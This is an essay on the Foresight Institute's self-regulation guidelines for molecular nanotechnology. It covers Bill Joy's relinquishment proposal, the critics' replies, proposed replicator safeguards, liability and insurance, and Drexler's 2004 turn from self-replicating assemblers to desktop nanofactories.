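# The Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology: developer self-regulation as an alternative to relinquishment

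## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the nanotechnologists' reply

The Foresight Guidelines are rules for the safe development of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of manufacturing things molecule by molecule. Advocates of the technology drafted them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, published them in June 2000 and revised them until 2006. Two organisations in Palo Alto sponsored the workshop: the Foresight Institute, an educational nonprofit, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation. The Guidelines were an exercise in self-regulation, in which developers would write their own rules and follow them voluntarily. In April 2000, before the Guidelines were published, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for the world to give up the most dangerous technologies altogether, including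 nanotechnology.

### Assemblers, replicators and grey goo

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) does not exist yet. In version 3.7 of the Guidelines, published in June 2000, the Foresight Institute defined it as the ability "to program matter with molecular precision" and to scale the result up to products of any size. MNT is very different from the nanomaterials already on sale. Carbon nanotubes count as nanotechnology in the broad sense, but, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out, they cannot be used to program the manufacture of large objects.

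The idea owes most to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which describes an assembler, a molecular-scale machine that builds structures by moving reactive molecules into position. Drexler's version has about a million atoms and looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, conveyors bring up molecules, and the arm puts each one where a chemical reaction will bond it to the workpiece. An assembler cannot copy itself unaided, since it needs materials, energy and instructions. Combining it with the tape, the reader, some machinery for processing chemicals and a simple computer makes a replicator, a machine that can build another like itself.

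Drexler estimated how fast such a machine might multiply. He put its parts at under 150 million atoms but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. Every copy also builds copies, so the population doubles each round and exceeds 68 billion after 36 rounds, or ten hours. If the atoms are carbon, one machine weighs roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the population reaches a tonne after about 66 doublings, or 18 hours, and the mass of the Earth after about 138, or 38 hours. Drexler gave these times only as "less than a day" and "less than two days". He added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then.

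A replicator that can work only inside a bottle is no threat to anyone outside it. People feared one that could feed on the living world. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones and turn the biosphere to dust within days, "at least if we make no preparation". This scenario became known as grey goo. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, prefer the term "global ecophagy", for replicators that convert living matter worldwide into copies of themselves. Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 largely to ensure that people prepared for such dangers.

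### Joy's argument

Joy had spoken at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989, but later stopped worrying because physicists persuaded him that the technology might not work soon, if ever. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's book and became alarmed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) estimated that the breakthrough to assemblers would come within about 20 years. The essay appeared in the April issue of *Wired*, though The Register (2000) had already commented on it on 17 March.

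Joy treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three might produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many", he wrote. Replication amplifies whatever went wrong at the start, whether or not anyone meant harm. In a conversation with Casey Walker of the *Wild Duck Review*, later reprinted as *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he compared a replicator to influenza and said that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw.

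He then asked who could cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons, he wrote, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large-scale activity. The new technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." And because companies rather than government laboratories were developing them, nobody could confine the knowledge as the United States had tried to do at Los Alamos.

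Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, in which nanomachines would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could keep it from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He thought that shields against any of these technologies would arrive too late and have side effects at least as bad as the original threat. He also told Walker that the attacker has the advantage because the defender has to be perfect.

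Joy also considered and dismissed escaping into space. He saw relinquishment as the only option left, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's argument works by elimination, so it depends on considering every option. He gave very little attention to the option the Guidelines address, that developers might agree to build only machines that cannot replicate out of control. He called some of Drexler's safeguards naive but went on to examine only the shield, a defense against replicators that have already escaped. He discussed regulation in a footnote, citing the engineer David Forrest's point that no developer could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so strict legal liability would in theory rule out the whole activity. Joy concluded that this left government regulation as the only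 protection, which he called "not a comforting thought".

Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. The country had reasoned that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so rogue states and terrorists would end up with them. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed, in 1972 and 1993. For the new technologies, Joy wanted a similar system of verification "on an unprecedented scale", with inspection of physical sites and cyberspace, and new protections for intellectual property so that companies would accept being monitored. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on violators, even at great personal sacrifice. He admitted the main difficulty, which is that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes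 harder to distinguish from permitted work, and these technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses.

### A draft that was already a year old

Drafting of the Guidelines began before Joy's article appeared, although they are often described as an answer to it. The Monterey workshop ran from 19 to 21 February 1999, about 14 months before the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. The participants included Drexler, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, Christine Peterson of Foresight, and Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The group agreed to review the draft among themselves, discuss it at Foresight meetings during 1999 and then put it on the web. Jacobstein (2006) gives the subsequent history in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*. He led discussions in May and November 1999, Merkle attached a draft to testimony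 before Congress in June of that year, and Jacobstein referred to it in a talk at Stanford in January 2000.

The text was not secret, but Foresight had not published it widely. The participants were still debating whether it was ready when Joy's article came out. Robert Freitas, a specialist in medical nanotechnology, then critiqued the draft, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. In May 2000 Foresight held a workshop session on version 3.6 and invited Joy, who made several suggestions, including one about insurance that went into the next version. Foresight announced the publication of version 3.7 on 14 June.

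Jacobstein does not say that Joy's article settled the debate over whether to publish the Guidelines, though the order of events suggests that it may have. Foresight Institute's announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), traces the document to the Monterey workshop and to Drexler's thinking since the late 1970s, and leaves Joy out. The Guidelines answer Joy's proposal in substance, but they did not begin as a reply to it. Their drafters had already been working on self-regulation, the option he passed over. They published the Guidelines while the field was widely discussing his proposal, and included an argument against bans.

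### The 99.99 per cent argument

Version 3.7 of the guidelines states that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but that a ban that was 99.99% effective would lead to development "by the 0.01% that evaded and ignored the ban". This passage concerns adding molecular nanotechnology to the weapons treaties, and it acknowledges reasonable arguments on both sides and gives no group endorsement to any treaty. Merkle made the argument without qualification in an interview he dates to 27 June 2000, saying that relinquishment, unless it is absolutely 100 per cent effective, "is not effective at all". In the same interview passage, which Foresight reprinted in *Merkle to ACM*, he argued that a nearly perfect ban only ensures that the most responsible people stay out and that those who ignore calls for relinquishment do the work.

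The percentages are rhetorical, but the argument behind them is serious. On this argument, a partial ban is worse than useless because it changes who develops the technology first. Joy's critics also accepted his premise that the technology is easy to build, but concluded that the world can't give it up, rather than that it must. If knowledge alone is enough, and the raw material is as common as carbon, inspectors have no equivalent of uranium to track. Jacobstein concedes that controls on nuclear weapons have been partly effective and attributes this to the scarcity of the materials.

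A ban would also give up large benefits. Version 3.7 of the Guidelines anticipated that MNT would bring new medicine, clean manufacturing and material abundance for the four-fifths of humanity who lack it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), whose conversation had first alarmed Joy, asked in his reply, *Promise and Peril*, whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on bioengineered treatments was to stop because somebody might misuse it.

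The philosopher Max More opposed relinquishment most strongly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published by the Extropy Institute, a group that advocates human enhancement, he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. Relinquishment would be the rational bet if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and required little sacrifice, but More denied both. He put the chance of a successful global ban at practically zero and considered a partial ban unilateral disarmament. He also counted every death from disease or ageing that the technology might have prevented as a harm of relinquishment.

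Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection in remarks excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He said that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to decide in advance which technologies to forgo. This objection counts against giving up a whole field, but much less against giving up a particular kind of machine whose danger is easy to state.

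### Does the argument favour guidelines?

If 0.01 per cent of developers are beyond the reach of inspectors and criminal law, they would surely ignore a voluntary code too, since they would have less to fear from breaking it. More granted that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even modest restraints, and he concluded that open societies must speed up their own research to be able to defend themselves. Merkle likewise wanted a vigorous research programme in democratic countries to "pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes". The 99.99 per cent argument therefore supports guidelines only if responsible developers will stay ahead and use their lead to build defences that work.

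Staying ahead is less obviously safe than Merkle and More made it sound. Joy's biological weapons example rests on a difference between inventing and copying. If the first replicator takes a huge effort and the second takes almost none, the responsible developers who build the first are also doing the hard part for everyone else. A leaky ban might still delay development for a long time. In 1998, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, researchers had barely begun to work on actual assembler designs, and Foresight's own announcement put full development decades away. If the 0.01% who evade a ban are a few people in a basement, they would not obviously succeed, but they might well if they include a government. Jacobstein had governments in mind when he pointed to China's research programme, and this makes the argument considerably stronger. But the argument is then about rivalry between states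 and no longer depends on the percentage. By 2006 Jacobstein had himself softened the wording to say that a leaky ban "could" lead to development by those who evaded it, where the 2000 wording was "would".

Joy's critics partly conceded his objection to defensive shields. In a later essay, *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil accepted that safeguards built into responsibly made machines do not remove the threat of grey goo, and said that a nanotechnological immune system must be in place before such scenarios become possible. Jacobstein conceded that skilled attackers could program an immune system to attack itself, much as the body does in autoimmune disease. He replied that natural immune systems are also imperfect, yet nobody thinks them useless. Designers would need to build redundant layers and keep improving them.

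Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. Defences against viruses had evolved along with them, and he put the damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. Joy, who had spent 25 years on computer networking, had already explained why he doubted the comparison. Replication in a network at worst disables machines or takes the network down. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator than to a nuisance, but even an intense response may not be enough. On Drexler's figures, if a defence destroyed 99.99% of a population of replicators and then stopped, the population would recover in a little over 13 doublings, or less than four hours. Real replicators scavenging in the open would presumably grow much more slowly than ones in a bottle of ideal chemicals, and a standing defence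 would go on killing them. Still, it is odd to reject a ban for being only 99.99% effective and then rely on a shield that nobody expects to do better. Joy has the opposite problem, since he demanded perfection of shields but not of verification.

The Guidelines by themselves do very little against deliberate misuse, but they do better against accidents. An honest company that follows sound design rules is less likely to release something by mistake, even if a few outlaws elsewhere ignore them. Accidents were the danger Joy told Walker he feared most, and the one for which the drafters could offer a precedent, in the rules biologists had adopted for recombinant DNA research.

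### Fine-grained relinquishment

By October 2000 Kurzweil was presenting the dispute as a matter of degree. He wrote that both he and Joy wanted technology to progress and thought its dark side needed active attention. If they disagreed, it was over the "granularity" of relinquishment. Kurzweil argued that abandoning a broad field would drive it underground, where the least responsible practitioners "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". But he thought developers could and should give up particular designs, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. His leading example was the Foresight guideline against building machines able to replicate in a natural environment. He also suggested banning replicators that carry their own instructions. Under Merkle's broadcast architecture, a replicator would have to get its instructions from a secure central server and could make nothing without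 it.

This brings the two sides much closer than their rhetoric did. Joy had never asked for an end to all research in the three fields. He wrote of technologies that are "too dangerous" and of verifying the relinquishment of "certain" ones, though he was vague about which. Kurzweil did not rely on voluntary restraint. He wanted regulators, immune systems and computer-assisted police surveillance, and he acknowledged the loss of privacy, as Joy had done in writing about verification. The 0.01% can also evade a ban on one type of machine, as they can any other ban. Fine-grained relinquishment does preserve the benefits of the technology, provided that safer designs can deliver them.

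The main remaining difference is that Joy proposed to restrict knowledge, while Kurzweil and the Foresight Guidelines proposed to restrict devices and let knowledge grow. If Joy was right that knowledge alone is enough to do the damage, a rule about devices restrains only the people willing to obey it, while the means of breaking it become steadily easier to find.

"I stand by everything I wrote", Joy told Reiss (2003) in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for *Wired*, and he thought very few of his critics had considered the matter well. Yet his remedy by then sounded rather like theirs. He did not want government to regulate the research because he thought centralised strategies don't work. Instead, scientific communities "have to police themselves", with an oath for scientists and leadership from international organisations. When Reiss asked what would make scientists accept being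 told what to do, Joy answered, "Catastrophe." He had drafted a book of prescriptions but was holding it back because they did not satisfy him. Jacobstein later used comments from Joy, among others, in preparing version 5 of the Guidelines in 2005.

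## What the 2000 Guidelines asked of developers

The Foresight Institute's June 2000 version of the Guidelines is a short document. It has an introduction, general principles, development principles and specific design guidelines. The rules on development and design use the word "must" only once: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Almost everything else is something developers "should" do, and evolution and mutation are only "discouraged."

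The prohibition covers what a machine can do, wherever its owner keeps it. A company that built a replicator able to live on soil would break the rule even if the machine never left a vault. This is a sensible guard against accidents, since containment can fail. A factory could still use replicators to multiply its own machinery in a vat, provided they would stop copying themselves if they got out. It could even use machines that carry a full set of their own instructions, which Kurzweil suggested banning, because the Guidelines include a separate rule on encrypting those instructions.

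The drafters did not define "natural, uncontrolled environment". Forrest, the engineer whose argument about liability Joy had quoted, had been more exact in a 1989 paper for an MIT course on law, technology and public policy. He wanted to regulate machines that can replicate in nature under any conditions and on any materials normally found there, and he counted the insides of people and other living things as part of the environment. A developer working from version 3.7 would have had to decide alone whether a sewer or a petrol tank counted as such an environment.

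### Cutting the machine off from something it needs

The Guidelines suggested making a device absolutely dependent on a single artificial fuel or on an artificial "vitamin", an ingredient not found in any natural environment. A replicator that needs such a vitamin may find carbon and energy in a river, but it cannot keep copying itself without the missing ingredient. A spill might release some of the vitamin along with the machines, but only enough for a limited number of copies. The safeguard fails if nature contains a substitute that the designer overlooked, or if someone who can make the vitamin deliberately supplies it.

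Freitas and Merkle, who both helped to draft the Guidelines, point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a diamond-based assembler would get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so it would not compete with living things for carbon. But needing these hydrocarbons is a weaker safeguard than needing a true "vitamin", an artificial ingredient not found in nature, because butane occurs in natural gas.

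Under the broadcast architecture, the machine lacks information rather than an ingredient. A central computer sends instructions, for example as pressure pulses, to many simple constructors, which carry them out without storing them. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. The cell stops making protein if the messages stop.

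A constructor that acts on any signal it receives could be hijacked, much as a virus takes over a cell by getting the ribosomes to follow viral instructions. The Guidelines recommended encrypted instruction sets to discourage "irresponsible proliferation and piracy". The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose comments appear in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found encryption against hijacking the most interesting idea in the Guidelines, and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses. But encryption doesn't help once an attacker controls the transmitter. It also doesn't stop anyone from attaching a computer and a tape to the constructor, which is how Drexler turned an assembler into a replicator.

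The drafters wanted some devices to depend on transmissions only for replication, and others for operation as well. If devices need the signal only to copy themselves, losing it stops the population from growing but leaves existing devices running. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites a stricter rule from BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest. Under that rule, a robot's motion and weapons must lose power within one second after the transmitter stops.

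### Parts, dates and records

Designers could also route control signals throughout a device so that its subassemblies do not function independently. A robot arm that broke off, or that a thief cut out, would then not work until somebody worked out how to supply the missing signals.

A termination date would stop machines that people had lost or forgotten. It would have to be a calendar date that every copy inherits, because a lifespan counted from manufacture would restart with each copy and the population could continue indefinitely. Even a calendar date does little against a fast replicator. At Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds per copy, one replicator with a day left could go through 86 doublings and become about 1.5 million tonnes of replicators, given enough raw material.

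A limit on the number of copies would work much better. Forrest suggested building a counter into the hardware that would stop replication after, for example, 20 generations. Twenty doublings produce about a million machines, which would together weigh about 20 billionths of a gram at the size Drexler described. Version 3.7 of the Guidelines asked in general terms for designs that limit proliferation, but its list of mechanisms did not include a counter.

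Built-in stops have been tried in agriculture, where researchers developed "terminator" systems to keep the genes of modified crops from spreading to related plants nearby. Freitas and Merkle say these systems had "only limited success".

An audit trail showing which machine made which copies would help investigators trace a leak and courts assign blame, which gives developers a reason to take care. But it would not prevent harm by itself, and people who build machines in secret are unlikely to keep accurate records. The Guidelines also do not specify who would hold the records or have the right to read them.

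The drafters called for further research on all these mechanisms. In *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, an abstract for a talk at Foresight's ninth conference, Jacobstein said he would address, among other questions, the technical strengths and weaknesses of the safeguards.

### Why a faulty copy should fail

A change in a replicator's design could remove any of these safeguards. If a copying error ended a replicator's need for the vitamin, it could live where its relatives could not, and natural selection would spread the change. The Guidelines therefore said that replicated information should be free of errors, and they discouraged both evolution within a manufacturing system and mutation outside sealed laboratories.

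Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of an earlier book Drexler cowrote, describes a possible sealed laboratory. A wall one centimetre thick around a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across would be like a wall kilometres thick around a person. Researchers could build anything inside, even something deliberately dangerous, and only information would come out.

Evolution requires replicators that multiply, pass on their characteristics and vary. Without variation, Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, selection can still favour one type over another, but nothing new arises. Drexler thought machines were less prone to evolve because a mechanical design usually needs several coordinated changes before it works again. He concluded that building a replicator capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal" (quoted in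 *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). However, the Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* argues that evolution happens in the genome, not the body, and so depends on whether workable designs lie close together. If small errors in the instructions often produced another working machine, even a rigidly mechanical replicator might evolve.

Under version 3.7 of the Guidelines, any replicator that carries enough information to describe its own manufacture should encrypt that information so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". This makes a copying error less likely to produce another working design.

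Suppose a machine's blueprint is a million bits long and stored in encrypted form. To reproduce, the machine decodes the blueprint, builds a new machine from it, and then copies the encrypted version bit by bit into the new machine's memory. If one bit is copied incorrectly, the new machine is still sound, because its parent built it from intact plans, but the blueprint it carries has an error.

Without encryption, one wrong bit would change one detail of the daughter's plans, perhaps the length of a rod. Most such changes would do harm or make no difference, but occasionally one might produce a machine that coped a little better outside the vat, and its descendants would inherit the improvement. With suitable encryption, the same error makes about half of the million bits come out wrong when the daughter decodes the plans, so the result is effectively random. Even if 2^900,000 of the 2^1,000,000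 possible texts described a working replicator, the daughter's chance of holding one of them would be 1 in 2^100,000, a number about 30,000 digits long. The daughter therefore leaves no working descendants.

Whether encryption keeps a replicator from evolving depends on the cipher. Some common ciphers scramble a text one bit at a time, so a single error in the encrypted text causes a single error in the decrypted plans, and the replicator could evolve as if the plans were unencrypted. The Guidelines specified what the encryption should achieve and left the method to the developer.

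Freitas and Merkle also suggest a checksum, a number computed from the blueprint to detect changes. If the checksum is wrong, the machine halts, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. This is tidier than letting it try to build from a corrupted blueprint, but a fault in the checking mechanism could disable the safeguard.

Neither method catches a defect that one replicator passes to the next without any change to the blueprint. The nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, imagined a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds likely to have the same error. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that spread without any change in DNA. He wanted designers to audit a replicator against the mutations it was likely to suffer, but nobody can do that properly without a detailed design.

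A person can design a dangerous machine more easily than a mutation can produce one by accident. They can edit the decoded plans and encrypt the new version, or leave out the encryption. If they keep it, it will protect the dangerous design from copying errors just as well as it would protect a safe one. If three independent safeguards each fail once in a million times, all three fail together once in 10^18 times, but a hostile designer can omit all three. Freitas and Merkle concede in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the possibility of building safe systems does not stop anyone from building dangerous ones.

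### Access, liability and insurance

Because the design rules were voluntary, the Guidelines also proposed incentives to follow them. Anyone could have the products of MNT unless this threatened global security, but access to the technology for developing them would be limited, "whenever possible", to responsible actors who had agreed to use the Guidelines. A running shoe made by molecular machines is about as dangerous as any other shoe, but a machine that can make more machines poses a greater risk. Governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow responsible principles would, "if possible", have less access to intellectual property, technology and markets.

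This arrangement is a kind of club, worth belonging to only while its members own tools that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Every member also has a commercial reason to make an exception and sell to an outsider. The drafters did not say who would decide which developers were responsible. James Von Ehr, the chief executive of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Merkle and Freitas, made a more practical proposal in the Foresight Institute announcement. He said that grant-making agencies, even military ones, should require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before funding advanced work.

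The Guidelines also called for legal liability for accidental or wilful misuse, and criminal prosecution where appropriate. According to the Foresight Institute, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, to close "the economic incentives loop". Version 3.7 replaced this with a discount that insurers could offer to organisations that certified their compliance. The discount is weaker than a requirement because it gives no incentive to developers who buy no insurance.

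Insurance also faces an objection from Forrest that Joy had quoted. Strict liability makes whoever carries on a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, even without carelessness, so that they treat the risk to others as a cost of their own. Forrest argued that this would in theory rule out the technology, because no developer could pay for the loss of the biosphere, and added that nobody would be left to collect the damages.

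In practice, liability would probably deter too little rather than too much. A company with $100 million in assets can lose at most $100 million, so a lawsuit threatens it equally whether its machines might destroy a town or a continent. An insurer's losses are likewise limited to its capital, so its premiums would reflect fires, injuries and small leaks but almost none of the cost of a catastrophe. Insurance therefore works worst for the accident that the central prohibition is meant to prevent. It could still do some good, because an insurer might demand evidence before giving a discount, and the habits that prevent small leaks may prevent large ones.

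Joy took no comfort in being left with government regulation, but Forrest had meant his argument to recommend it. Forrest cited the legal scholar Michael Baram, who had found that voluntary standards succeeded in place of regulation when people understood the technology and its risks well and the potential liability was large enough to force companies to behave responsibly. Forrest thought that nanotechnology easily met the liability condition but might not meet the one about understanding. He wanted producers, users and other interested groups to write the standards together, and a government agency to enforce them.

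### Nobody to inspect or approve

Forrest's plan included much that version 3.7 left out. He borrowed from the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical. Developers of hazardous nanomachines would likewise have to give advance notice, even for laboratory work, or face civil and criminal penalties. Teams of well-paid inspectors would work at the most important sites, and the agency would rotate them to reduce the risk of corruption. The closest monitoring would begin with the first assembler and end once sealed laboratories were available. The chapter Drexler cowrote would also require an experimental device to pass a regulatory inspection before it became an approved product.

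Under version 3.7, developers were to judge their own designs and did not have to demonstrate their safety to anyone. They would certify their compliance only if they wanted cheaper insurance. There was no inspector and no prior approval. Other developers could withhold their technology from anyone who broke the central prohibition, but the violator faced no legal penalty unless ordinary law imposed one. The drafters' own precedent, the US National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, did provide reviewers, and privately funded researchers voluntarily submitted their plans to them. When the Foresight Institute later recast the Guidelines as scorecards in version 4, developers were still to assess themselves.

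No assembler existed in 2000, and the drafters regarded their text as a beginning. They wrote that the Guidelines would eventually need to be specific enough to form the basis of "a legally enforceable framework". Possible means of enforcement included certified laboratories, random inspections, pressure from professional societies, insurance requirements and stiff penalties. The drafters admitted that enforcement would be "inherently imperfect", but said that unpredictable inspections followed by swift and predictable consequences might still be better than the alternatives. This seems inconsistent with their objection to a ban that could not be fully enforced, although imperfect regulation would at least let responsible developers keep working.

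The Guidelines also warned that later versions must not become so restrictive that they drive research underground. Dyson thought the existing version was perhaps already "a bit too cautious", but he noted that Foresight could relax it with experience, as biologists had relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA.

The Guidelines were more hesitant about treaties and endorsed none. They warned that adding MNT to the weapons treaties would put the United States and other countries that follow rules at an economic and military disadvantage. They called on governments and non-governmental organisations to find effective ways of restricting misuse without restricting peaceful or defensive work, but did not say what, other than a treaty, would bind a government. They suggested that "moral repugnance" may have held back biological weapons even though these are relatively easy to make. Biological weapons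 are also subject to a treaty, however, so the example does not show how much repugnance can do without one.

Freitas went further than the group. In his own work in 2000, he called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological replicators that forage for themselves. He and Merkle quoted that call in their 2004 book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and argued that national and international law should prohibit any artificial replicator that was not inherently safe. By "inherently safe" they meant a replicator that cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material.

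## Drexler's turn away from grey goo and the revised Guidelines

In June 2004 Drexler said that grey goo, the danger he had made famous, was a distraction from more serious ones. He and Phoenix had just published a short paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that desktop factories could do the work people had expected of self-replicating assemblers, without containing anything that could escape and multiply. Within months, Foresight revised the Guidelines to match this argument.

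### From assemblers to factories

Replicators had seemed necessary because a single assembler would be far too slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an assembler placing a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Finishing in an hour would take 14 trillion assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to build one and let the population double 44 times, as living things multiply. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release about the paper, Drexler's early focus on self-replication came from the biological model he had used in his first article on the subject, in 1981.

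Drexler dropped that model in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular manufacturing. He and his colleagues then concentrated on the nanofactory, a desktop-scale factory whose molecular machines stay in fixed positions. When he spoke to Open Philanthropy (2015), he still thought it important to distinguish the capabilities described in *Engines of Creation* from those in *Nanosystems*.

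A nanofactory would work by convergent assembly, a scheme of Merkle's in which machines make tiny blocks and larger machines join these into bigger blocks, stage by stage, until the product is finished. If each stage joins eight cubes into one twice as wide, 20 stages turn blocks a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across into an object about 10 centimetres wide. The machines resemble the conveyor belts and robots in an ordinary factory. The Foresight Institute says a machine that came loose would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

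The word "exponential" in the paper's title still applies, because a nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory. If a one-kilogram factory built another each day, and every new factory did the same, there would be about a billion of them after 30 days, weighing about a million tonnes. But people would have to supply a million tonnes of purified chemicals, along with power and instructions, and the growth would end if they stopped.

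### The argument of 2004

Phoenix and Drexler argue in their abstract, which the Foresight Institute reprinted, that such systems can be safe because they need not be able to move about, use natural resources or "undergo incremental mutation". A nanofactory runs on prepared feedstock, so its machinery could not use anything in soil or seawater. Its instructions come from outside, so it carries no blueprint that could change from one generation to the next. Its tools are fixed to a frame, so they cannot move around to collect raw materials.

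Turning this into grey goo would take a great deal of deliberate engineering. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, listed five capabilities that a runaway replicator would have to combine in one small package. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the list:

- mobility, to travel through the environment;
- a shell, to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light;
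- control, meaning a full set of blueprints and computers to interpret them;
- metabolism, to break down random chemicals into simple feedstock;
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into machinery.

A nanofactory has only the last of these. The Center concluded that developing and using molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident".

Phoenix and Drexler then argue that manufacturers would gain nothing from doing the engineering, since a factory is simpler and more efficient. Armies would also have better uses for their money, because weapons that do not replicate would be easier to build. The abstract therefore describes replicators as possible "with great difficulty and little incentive" and treats the dangers of the technology as mainly a matter of military competition and arms control.

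Phoenix and Drexler wrote that the construction of anything resembling a dangerous replicator "can and should be prohibited". Their position strengthens the case for Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, which depends on safer designs delivering the benefits of MNT. If they are right that nanofactories can deliver those benefits, honest developers would lose almost nothing from a ban on free-living replicators.

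Weapons are a much harder problem. A missile made in a nanofactory need not contain a replicator, so dependence on an artificial vitamin or a broadcast signal would not make it safer. A company could perhaps lock the factories it sells to prevent them from making certain products, but a government could leave its own factories unlocked. Rivals would also find it very hard to assess a country that could keep doubling its number of factories for a month before making any weapons. Phoenix and Drexler wrote that arms control should address this, but they offered no simple technical remedy.

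### Freitas keeps replicators in view

Freitas agreed that molecular manufacturing could be safe and that free-living replicators were undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary, but he replied that this "does not imply that they cannot be built, or that nobody will build them". This seems right, since people write computer viruses that earn them nothing. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology drew the same comparison. It granted that goo would have essentially no commercial or military value, but warned of irresponsible hobbyists and of blackmail.

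In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Drexler (2004) put the point more strongly than in the paper, writing that there was "no incentive for anyone" to do the work. The paper's claim of "little incentive" is easier to defend.

The two men were close on policy. Freitas noted that Phoenix and Drexler had partly echoed his 2000 call for a moratorium. He wanted regulation to get stricter as the danger increased, as it does for pyrotechnics. Anyone can buy a highway flare, only military specialists can get high-yield plastic explosives, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a handful of nations. Since some people would break any ban, he also wanted close monitoring and defences in place beforehand.

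He expected these defences to work because people already have defences against harmful bacteria and viruses, and he thought the mechanical versions would be "equally effective, or even superior". He gave little evidence for this. Living replicators have evolved alongside the organisms they attack, whereas an artificial one would be new to the biosphere. Freitas himself acknowledged that even invasive species can do severe damage before the biosphere adapts.

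The disagreement is therefore mostly about priorities. Drexler argues persuasively that an ordinary manufacturer would not make grey goo by mistake, but his argument does much less to rule out someone making it on purpose, which is what Freitas was preparing for.

### Did the scare damage the field?

Drexler thought that grey goo had harmed nanotechnology. He recalled that in 1986 he had feared the public would be so taken with the benefits that they would ignore the dangers, and had therefore sketched a worst case. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate popular ideas of the subject. Meanwhile, the word "nanotechnology" had spread to many almost unrelated kinds of research. He said that efforts to separate that research from the scare led to false scientific denials of his original ideas.

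When asked what he would change, Drexler said he would still have described the risks, but would have chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo", and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have started sooner to describe a desktop factory, a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

Surveys of the time do not support Drexler's account of popular opinion, and they suggest that the public had independently reached his own view of the dangers. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) summarises a March 2005 workshop talk by the communication researcher Dietram Scheufele, whose team surveyed 706 Americans in 2004. Respondents worried most about losing their privacy, and also about a new arms race and lost jobs. They worried least about self-replicating robots. Jane Macoubrie gave groups of citizens information about nanotechnology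 and asked for their concerns. They ranked military uses as the most important drawback, and based their concerns largely on experience rather than on fears of runaway robots.

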